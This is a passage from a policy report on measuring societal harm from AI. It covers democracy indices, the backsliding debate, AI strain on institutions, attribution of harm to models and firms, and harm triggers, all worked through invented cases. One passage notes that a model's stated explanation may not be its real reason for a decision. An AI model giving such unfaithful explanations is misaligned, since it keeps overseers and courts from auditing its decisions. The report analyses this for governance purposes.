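4. Software combines related answers into components scored from 0 to 1, then combines the components into an index. The uncertainty carries through to the final score.

The Electoral Democracy Index has five components: the right to vote, whether officials are elected, clean elections, freedom of association, and freedom of expression, which includes the press. The formula is

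index = (A + P) / 2

where A is a weighted average of the components and P is their product. The last three components each have a weight of a quarter, and the other two have an eighth each. Multiplying the components means that weakness in one reduces the value of the rest, since a clean election is worth less if nobody may criticize the government.

A country that scores 1 for both voting rights and elected officials and 0.9 for everything else has an index of 0.83. If its score for freedom of expression alone fell to 0.5, the index would drop to 0.62.

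V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index leaves out the courts. The broader Liberal Democracy Index includes them, along with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. The choice of index affects the size of the measured decline. Between 2024 and 2025, the electoral score for the United States fell from 0.84 to 0.74, while its liberal score fell from 0.75 to 0.57. The largest declines were in checks on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression. Of these, the electoral index covers only freedom of expression.

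The scores are estimates, and V-Dem's 68% intervals for the United States in 2025 run from 0.51 to 0.62 on the liberal index and from 0.69 to 0.79 on the electoral index. Even so, only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly observations since 1789 show a larger one-year fall on the liberal index than the American one in 2025. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion.

### The size of fall that counts

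V-Dem researchers call a move away from democracy "autocratization". *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025. It looks for small yearly falls in the electoral index that add up to more than 0.1.

*Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020) gives the detailed rules, which the researchers have since adjusted slightly. An episode can begin only when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in one year. It ends if the country goes five years without another fall of that size, or if the score recovers by 0.03 in a single year or by 0.1 more gradually.

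These rules keep random fluctuations out of the count, but they can miss a slow decline. A country that lost 0.009 every year would never start an episode, even though it would lose 0.18 in 20 years, about as much as the United States fell on the liberal index in 2025.

A severity score based only on recent change would drop to zero once the damage was complete. Nord and colleagues note that Russia and Türkiye left the list of autocratizing countries because autocratization there had succeeded and their scores had stopped falling.

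### Governance ratings and trust surveys

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators and the OECD's trust survey are the main alternatives, and they measure different things.

| Measure | Who judges | What it covers | Weakness for Case D |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Experts on each country | Elections, rights, courts, legislature, press | Experts' standards may drift |
| World Bank indicators | Dozens of existing surveys and ratings, combined | Six areas, including rule of law, corruption and government effectiveness | Mixes the independence of institutions with their efficiency |
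| OECD trust survey | The public | Trust in government, courts, police, media and others | People may trust institutions that have lost their independence |

The World Bank's governance scores draw partly on V-Dem, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. For most of the scores' history, the World Bank set the world average to zero every year. This still allows comparisons between countries, but the scores would not have moved if every country's courts had weakened equally.

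In the OECD's 2023 survey of 30 countries, 39% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 44% had low or no trust. Such figures show whether citizens accept their institutions, which matters for tasks such as tax collection and vaccination. As a measure of Case D, they have the same flaw as the Swiss indicator for public confidence.

### The dispute over democratic decline

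Political scientists disagree about whether democracy has declined worldwide or experts have just become gloomier. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at facts that require little judgment and found few signs of a decline. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached their term limits 234 times and tried to stay on in 60 of those cases, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail had risen, but the number murdered had fallen.

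Little and Meng suspect that years of news about democratic decline have led experts to judge the same conduct more harshly. V-Dem's model can correct for one expert who is stricter than the others, but would have difficulty correcting for all of them becoming stricter together. Little and Meng accept that leaders may instead now be using subtler methods that their factual data don't capture.

Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom help run V-Dem, reply that those facts set a very low bar. On one scale of electoral competition, the bottom five of seven levels all describe legislatures in which opposition parties won no seats, so a government could do a great deal of damage without lowering its score.

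They also argue that general pessimism among experts should lower scores for every country and every question. Between 2012 and 2022, the electoral index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. Scores for elections were the least likely to fall, while scores for censorship and free expression were among the most likely. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed their earlier ratings, and those who did were not systematically more negative.

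Little and Meng answer in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that none of this directly tests for a shared shift in standards. They also reasonably ask why leaders aren't staying in power longer if they have weakened rights and courts.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, which surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. About half, chosen at random, had to think about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. Their ratings were 0.04 lower than the others' on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% CI 0.11 lower to 0.02 higher). The same prompt did make them significantly gloomier about their country's restaurants. These results are reassuring about the experts' professional judgment, but one survey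 question is a much weaker influence than ten years of news coverage.

Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that experts who had rated countries for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts. This is stronger evidence against unusual pessimism among V-Dem's recruits than against pessimism shared by the whole profession.

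*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, tried a compromise, using observable facts to estimate the scores experts would give. Little and Meng say the resulting trend was nearly identical to their own, yet Weitzel and colleagues read it as evidence of decline. Part of the dispute is therefore about how large a change must be to count as a decline.

The dispute matters less for Case D than for the world average, because both sides accept that some countries have become less democratic. Little and Meng name Hungary and Venezuela. But the dispute does affect how slow declines are measured. If experts' standards tightened by just over 0.01 a year, the drift alone would register as an episode of autocratization within ten years. A sensible check is to subtract the average change in similar countries, since a worldwide change in experts' mood would lower that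 average too. This would not correct for a change in mood among the experts on one country.

### Floods of machine-written submissions

None of these indices shows why an institution weakened. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes seven ways AI could do such damage, four of which mainly concern institutions rather than beliefs. The paper explains how each could happen but doesn't measure any of them, so the counts suggested below are only a starting point.

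Public agencies rely on the effort it takes to write a comment, an appeal or a records request to keep the number within what their staff can read. AI removes most of that effort. Even without AI, activists sent Maricopa County in Arizona so many records requests after the 2020 US election that it had to divert staff from running elections. An agency that can't cope may respond with fees or complicated forms, which are hardest on people with little time or money.

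Public comments are easy to count, but a high count doesn't prove that AI is responsible or that it did harm. In 2017, before modern chatbots, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI can also raise the count without doing harm, for example by helping someone with poor English send a first complaint.

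Backlogs are a better sign that an institution is failing to do its work. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had nearly 80,000 open cases in September 2025, about twice as many as before the pandemic. AI did not cause most of that growth, so anyone trying to detect its effect would have to look for growth beyond the existing upward trend.

### Decisions nobody can audit

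If an official refuses someone a benefit, a court can question that official under oath. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI decisions are harder to check because the explanation a model gives may not be the real reason for its answer, a system may make millions of decisions, and trade secrets may prevent investigators from examining the system.

Human supervision doesn't automatically solve this. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and found that users often failed to follow the procedures meant to keep humans in control. Security agencies frequently ran centralized systems without formal oversight, while in fragmented systems so many parties shared responsibility that it was hard to hold any of them accountable.

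The appeal rate is hard to interpret without the success rate of those appeals. In American Medicare plans run by private insurers, patients appealed about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in 2023, according to the health research group KFF, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures cover human and automated decisions together. If appeals became rarer and their success rate fell, the decisions might be improving, but if the success rate stayed the same, people might be giving up on challenging bad decisions.

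Agencies could also test auditability directly by giving reviewers 500 randomly chosen decisions and counting how many they can reconstruct from the records. No national figures of this kind seem to exist.

### Dependence on a few providers

A government that buys an AI model also gets the developer's choices about what the model will discuss, refuse or treat as reasonable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that these defaults could move decisions about values from elected officials to a few companies. Governments also depend on the suppliers of chips and cloud computing, who can cut off access. Openly available models reduce dependence on the developer's choices, because a country can adapt them itself, but they still need chips.

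One way to summarize supplier shares is to square each share and add the results. A ministry that buys 80% of its AI services from one company and 20% from another scores 0.68, while one that divides its spending equally among four companies scores 0.25. But if all four companies rent computers from the same cloud provider, the 0.25 score greatly understates the ministry's risk. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60% of the world cloud market in 2025. Shares of government use would be more relevant, but officials would have to compile them from procurement records.

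### Power held by fewer people

Governments that need citizens less have less reason to listen to them, as in gradual disempowerment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that citizens who lost one kind of power could usually compensate with another, for example by protesting when rich people captured a government. AI might weaken several kinds of power at once.

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports that 55% of a European expert panel were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democracy, and 46% about disinformation.

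One possible measure is the share of tax revenue that comes from ordinary people's earnings. In OECD countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions together raise about half of all tax revenue. If that share fell steadily while taxes on AI companies grew, governments would depend less on workers. The share would change slowly, though, and ordinary tax reforms would also affect it.

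### Reasons to expect less damage

Institutions adapted to the printing press and the internet, and they may adapt to AI. AI can also help them. When fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread in Taiwan, the government convened 447 randomly chosen citizens online, and software combined their proposals the same day. The resulting law passed with support from several parties, and impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who report this case, doubt that institutions will always adapt in time.

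Better-behaved models would help with some of these problems. An earlier draft, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026), argued that the risks would remain even if developers solved alignment. The more careful March version accepts that more honest explanations from models would make decisions easier to audit, but points out that a perfectly aligned model could still flood an agency with polite, accurate letters.

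### A score for Case D

The Delphi rubric left Case D between level 3, for weakened institutions, and level 4, for institutions that have broken down. V-Dem has a usable dividing line, which is to classify a country as a democracy only if it holds genuinely competitive elections and scores above 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral index.

Suppose the country in Case D starts at 0.83, as in the example above, and freedom of expression falls by the same amount every year for eight years while the other components stay the same. The ranges below use an uncertainty of ±0.05, as in V-Dem's 68% interval for the United States.

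| Freedom of expression, from 0.9 to | Electoral index after eight years | 68% range | Level | Total fall exceeds 0.1 | Fall is statistically clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.67–0.77 | 3 | Year 8 | Not within eight years |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57–0.67 | 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.41–0.51 | Probably 4 | Year 3 | Year 3 |

Level 3 is therefore the safer score for Case D, and level 4 is plausible if the press has almost no freedom left. The table probably understates the damage, because the electoral index leaves out the courts. A government that controls its judges can use them to disqualify rival candidates, which would lower the scores for elections. Assessors should also look at the liberal index and V-Dem's separate ratings of judicial independence.

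The last column assumes that the errors in the first and latest scores are independent. Under that assumption, the scores must differ by about 0.14 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Many of the same experts rate both years, so their errors may partly cancel out, and a smaller difference may be enough to show a real fall.

A fall therefore becomes detectable about three to eight years after the damage starts, or later if the decline is very slow. Publication adds a few months, since the scores describe the situation on 31 December and the 2026 report came out in March. Damage to elections can take longer to appear because experts answer questions about elections only in election years. Nord and colleagues' count for a given year can also rise later, because once a decline grows large enough to qualify, they date it back to the year it began.

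Officials who want an earlier warning could watch single indicators, such as government censorship, which can change before the whole index does. They could also log events, such as the dismissal of a judge or the closure of a newspaper. Democratic Erosion (2025), an academic consortium, considers event data well suited to showing how erosion happens in practice but harder to add up and compare across countries.

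The index also does not account for a country's population, so a fall of 0.2 counts the same in Iceland as in India. According to Nord and colleagues, democracy has fallen back to its 1995 level when countries are weighted equally, and to its 1978 level when they are weighted by population. A severity score for Case D should therefore report the population affected and how long the loss has lasted alongside the fall in the index, and it should stay in force until the institutions recover.

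## Attributing societal harm to a model and setting a trigger

Even if everyone agreed that Case B, in which a million people each lose a year of work, is a level 3 harm, no AI company would have to change its product and no ministry would have to help the workers. For a score to matter, somebody has to connect it to an actor and a decision. Attribution means working out how much of a harm is due to a given model, company or technology. A trigger is a score or measurement that obliges someone to act.

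### Four levels of attribution

When people ask how much of a harm AI caused, they could be comparing the actual world with any of four alternatives.

| Level | Compared with a world without | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | This model, but with all the others | Experiments that randomly give people this model or another |
| Company | Any of one company's models | Usage records, and data on where customers would go instead |
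| Industry | Any commercial AI | Differences between occupations or regions that adopted AI early and late |
| Technology | AI of this kind at all, including free models | A forecast of what would have happened without AI |

The attributable fraction that epidemiologists calculate for air pollution is best suited to measuring harm from a technology as a whole. For example, it could show that chatbots account for 1% of depression, but not which companies' chatbots are responsible.

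Outsiders find it much harder to trace harm to a particular model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices and that developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of one company that supplies training data, another that trains the model, a third that adapts it and a fourth that deploys it. It argues that if someone downstream removes the safeguards, that person or company should bear more liability and the original developer less.

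Trying to attribute harm to a particular model can also direct attention to the wrong models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticizes the EU's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities, because a less advanced model can do serious damage if its effects spread widely enough. In Case C, the fall in people's ability to recognize true news, a mediocre chatbot on a hundred million phones may matter more than the most advanced model.

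### Small contributions to a large total

Suppose four companies of equal size supply the AI behind the million layoffs in Case B. If one of them withdrew, 95% of its customers would switch to the other three and lay off the same people. The withdrawal would save only 5% of that company's 250,000 layoffs, or 12,500 jobs. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its marginal contribution is 12,500 lost jobs. The four contributions add up to 50,000, so the other 950,000 lost jobs are not included in any company's figure.

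In general,

marginal contribution = total harm × market share × (1 − share of customers who would switch)

When nearly all customers would switch to another company, each company's contribution is close to zero, however large the total. On the six-level scale, 12,500 lost jobs is level 2, although the layoffs as a whole are level 3. A rule that bound all four companies would leave customers with no company to switch to, so it could save up to a million jobs.

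The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the whole total among the companies. Each company's share is the harm it adds when it enters the market, averaged over every order in which the companies could have entered. The first to enter adds a great deal and the last adds 12,500, but because these four companies are identical, each gets an equal share of 250,000.

A developer's contribution to the risk of sudden catastrophe can also look small, but here the reason is that other developers may cause one anyway. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* led to an exchange about whether, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. One reply gives the example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Removing one developer lowers the chance of at least one disaster from 99.2% to 96%, so that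 developer's marginal contribution is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

AI companies have used this reasoning in their safety policies. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published policies compared their risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI said it would relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would stay more protective than the rival.

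Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitive when anyone can already get a dangerous model. But it fails for accidents that become more common as more people use a model, such as bad health advice, and most diffuse harm is of this kind. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

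The choice of baseline can hide growing total harm even if every company measures honestly. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world before modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers often don't specify which they use. If regulators allowed each new model to lower people's news judgment by up to one point compared with its predecessors, 20 models in five years could each lower it by half a point and pass, together producing the ten-point fall in Case C. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

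A fixed baseline would prevent this, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that fixed standards could handicap a developer whose rivals have weaker safeguards. On the other hand, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected risks in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

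### Shared responsibility in other fields

American drug companies once sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later, when few could prove which company had made the pills their mothers had taken. In 1980 the California Supreme Court ruled that manufacturers could be liable in proportion to their share of the market. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) thinks the same approach could work for AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models are similar, and some harms will appear only after years.

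Lior acknowledges that courts have rarely applied the rule beyond DES, partly because it suits interchangeable products. AI models differ in how often they are wrong and what they refuse to do. Under a pure market-share rule, a company whose chatbot did half as much damage per user would still pay according to its market share. One solution would be to weight each share by damage per user. If two companies each had half the market and one did twice as much damage per user, that company would pay two-thirds of the damages. Either version requires somebody with an injury to sue over, so it could help the workers in Case B but not most citizens in Case D, where the courts and press lose their independence.

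Compensation funds need less proof of causation. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* notes that the US vaccine injury fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury. It also cites the US law on polluted sites as a model in which each contributor pays its share unless it can show otherwise.

Emission budgets limit total emissions directly. The European Union caps greenhouse gases from the power stations, factories and airlines in its trading system, lowers the cap over time, and makes each operator hand over a permit for every ton it emits. This works because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and engineers can estimate emissions from the fuel burned. Nobody can measure at the source how much an AI model weakens people's judgment. Job losses are easier to count, but a cap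 on automation would also block its benefits, so a charge to fund support for displaced workers would probably be better.

Drug regulators continue to monitor medicines for harm after approving them. Doctors' reports are good for detecting rare and distinctive side effects, but much less so when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a randomized trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor who saw one patient on Vioxx have a heart attack had little reason to suspect the drug. AI companies could run a similar trial by keeping a random group of users on an older model for several months and comparing them with users of the newer one, without changing either model during that time.

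Banking regulation offers the closest precedent for a trigger based on diffuse harm. Each bank can look safe by itself while lending grows dangerously fast across the whole system. International rules therefore let regulators demand extra capital from every bank, without proving which one caused the boom, when the ratio of a country's total credit to GDP rises well above its long-term trend. Under the standard guide, the extra requirement starts when the gap reaches 2 percentage points and increases linearly to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points.

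An equivalent for AI would make every large supplier pay into a fund for displaced workers, in proportion to its revenue, and would raise the rate as job losses grew. Its main weakness would be calibration, because nobody has seen a country go through mass displacement by AI, whereas bank regulators could study many past credit booms and crises before choosing their numbers.

### What companies disclose

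Attributing harm to companies requires information from them, and they publish very little about harm. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But the model found only nine passages, in seven reports, about harm that had already happened. When the researchers read those passages, they found that only five, in four reports, described real incidents.

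They conclude that this almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents, not how often incidents occur. Annual reports are for shareholders, and a frank account of harm could invite a lawsuit. The harm label also covered only specific past incidents that AI had caused. A company that stopped hiring graduates would have no incident to disclose, so even completely candid reports could contain almost no diffuse harm.

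Companies mention societal effects as risks but rarely give details. In 2025, 8.5% of reports mentioned effects on the workforce, and 10.4% mentioned problems such as AI-generated misinformation and deepfakes. Only 4.3% of all reports described an AI risk with a specific mechanism and concrete controls or targets. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies disclose AI risks, similarly distinguishes acknowledging a risk from acting on it.

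A trigger therefore can't depend on what companies choose to put in their annual reports. A government could instead require each company to report a few numbers, such as how many people under 25 it hired into occupations where AI can do most of the work.

### The Berkeley thresholds

The most direct attempt to set triggers for societal harm is *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley. A November 2024 draft covered only capabilities that people could misuse. After workshops with outside experts, the researchers added discrimination, socioeconomic disruption and other harms that can build up gradually.

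Under one proposal, researchers and civil society would evaluate how severe systemic harms are, regulators would decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers would have to keep their models below that level. Developers would still be responsible for estimating the risk of single catastrophic events.

Crossing a threshold could stop a model's release, or it might only require stronger safeguards or rule out some uses. The researchers also recommend acting when the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes severe, because the estimates are uncertain. If the margin of error around a measurement includes the threshold, evaluators should collect more data.

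Their threshold for jobs is a system capable of displacing "a substantial number of jobs without adequate mitigations", such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to live. They don't say how many jobs would be substantial. The threshold also depends on welfare policy, so the same model could be acceptable in Denmark and intolerable in a country with no unemployment insurance. That may be morally right, but a developer could not tell by testing the model whether it crosses the threshold.

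The recommendations' threshold for misinformation requires "immediate severe harms" that rapid spread could make worse. False claims about vaccines during a pandemic would qualify, but Case C probably wouldn't because it takes five years. The word "immediate" can therefore exclude accumulating harm even from recommendations meant to cover it.

### Levels, rates and early indicators

A trigger can respond to a harm's level, how fast it is changing, or an early sign that it is coming, as the examples below illustrate.

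| Trigger | Example | Who measures | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level reached | AI has put 1% of a country's workforce out of a job for a year or more | National statistics office | The government, which supports the workers, and AI suppliers, which pay a charge |
| Rate of change | Scores on a yearly news test fall by three points or more in two years | An independent institute | Companies with the most-used chatbots, which must test whether their products contribute |
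| Early indicator | Experts report a marked rise in government censorship | A research group outside the country | AI suppliers, which must review their contracts with that government |

A level is the easiest trigger to explain and usually the slowest. Whether it is reached also depends on how officials count job losses. If the million layoffs in Case B happened evenly over four years, only about 250,000 of those workers would be unemployed at any one time. The statistics office should therefore count everyone who has lost a year of work since a fixed date and subtract the number it would have expected without AI. Case B would then set off the trigger in Portugal but not in the United States, where 1% of the workforce is about 1.7 million people.

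A trigger based on the rate of change can reveal a problem sooner. With 2,000 people in each year's test, the steady decline in Case C would set it off about three times in four after two years, when people had lost only four of the ten points. If nothing had changed, chance would set it off about once in 40 comparisons. Like V-Dem's rules for spotting democratic decline, this trigger can miss damage that is slow or already complete, so it works best alongside a limit on the total fall.

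Early indicators leave the most time to respond but cause the most false alarms, so the required response should take little effort and be easy to reverse. Reviewing a contract meets that standard better than canceling it. In Case D, the government also can't be in charge of the response if it is the one weakening the courts. AI suppliers have some leverage there because they can refuse to provide systems that monitor journalists or sort court cases.

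### The dispute over company safety policies

Company policies are an obvious place for such triggers because they already tie duties to measurements. The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping these policies narrow. Its criteria resemble those OpenAI uses to choose which capabilities to track, and it warns that sudden or irreversible harm may leave too little time for ordinary risk management. A safety team that also had to monitor unemployment and trust in the press might miss signs of a biological weapon.

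This is a good reason to give the two jobs to different teams and not to halt training overnight because of unemployment, but it is a weaker reason to leave slow harms out altogether. If a company has years to respond to a harm, it can use a slower procedure, with a yearly review and different staff.

Societal scores would also be political. The Frontier Model Forum notes that governments broadly agree about the risks in current policies, while views of other AI risks may depend on culture. A company that graded the health of a country's democracy would soon be accused of bias, perhaps with some justification. Leaving the harm out is a political choice too, so it would be better for someone other than the companies to do the grading. The Berkeley recommendations cite a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

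Companies may lack the means to fix the harms they measure. For example, no developer can run an unemployment insurance system. Yet the experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. Governments also got 4 or 5 for most risks, while the people affected usually got only 2 or 3. One expert held developers responsible because they choose a model's design and default settings. Developers also hold the usage data that researchers need. A fair policy would make developers responsible for design, default settings and usage data, and leave income support to governments.

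A trigger based only on harm, such as job losses, could stop automation that does more good than harm. The Berkeley researchers hold that no benefit justifies an intolerable risk, but want regulators to provide guidance on weighing risks against benefits below that level. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under high uncertainty and for harms that nobody can quantify. The objection to counting only harm is strongest when the trigger requires stopping the technology, and much weaker when it requires compensating the people harmed or collecting better data, because the benefits can then continue.

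Finally, people learn to game a measurement once something depends on it. An employer can leave vacancies unfilled instead of laying people off. A chatbot company can coach its users on the kinds of stories in the news test, and a government can send tax inspectors after journalists instead of jailing them. Researchers can make gaming harder, but not impossible, by keeping test questions secret, replacing them every year and comparing several measures that would be difficult to manipulate together. A trigger that leads to an investigation is less vulnerable to gaming than one that leads automatically to a fine, because investigators can check whether the number was manipulated.

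### Leaving these harms to governments

Governments have the clearest right to decide how much unemployment or distrust is too much, and they can tax and spend. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most countries that require systemic risk assessments assign them to public authorities. Only three provisions assign them to organizations that deploy AI. The EU and South Korea are exceptions that place the duty on the companies that provide AI.

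Governments can also act before they have a reliable score. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide that covers cases where nobody can estimate likelihood or severity. In those cases, the guide recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the ability to adapt. Better unemployment insurance, for instance, would help workers whether AI or a recession cost them their jobs.

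This approach has two gaps. Officials can't see how people use a model unless the company tells them, and in Case D the government may be causing the damage. Combining the two options is therefore more convincing than using either alone. Public bodies would set the levels, and independent bodies would measure the outcomes. A company's safety policy would specify which data it will share and what it will change when a trigger goes off.

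### An illustrative scorecard

The scorecard shows how the four invented cases might look with each judgment in its own column. The harm sizes for A, B and C use the six-level scale, but case D uses the Delphi rubric, so its level isn't comparable with the others. Confidence covers both the size of the harm and AI's part in it, because an assessor can be sure about one and not the other.

| Case | Size | Reversibility | Confidence | Responsible actor |
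|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cyberattack | Level 2: 60 deaths and $2 billion of damage | Deaths permanent, property replaceable | High for size and for AI's part | The model's developer and whoever was running it |
| B: lost jobs | Level 3: a million years of work, or $50–156 billion in pay | Mostly reversible, but some workers never recover their pay or die early | High for size, moderate for AI's part | Government for income support; AI suppliers and employers for data and part of the cost |
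| C: worse judgment of news | Level 2 for now, possibly 3 | Possibly reversible through education and better products | Low for both | A public regulator for the yearly test; large chatbot companies for experiments and product changes |
| D: weaker courts and press | Level 3, or 4 if institutions have broken down | Slow and uncertain, perhaps taking generations | Moderate for size, low for AI's part | Outside monitors for the warning; AI suppliers for their government contracts; other governments for diplomatic pressure |

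Low confidence should change the response without lowering the estimated size of the harm. For Case C, the sensible first duty is to run the yearly test. For Case D, the courts could fail before anyone proves AI's part, so suppliers should review their contracts while the evidence is still weak.
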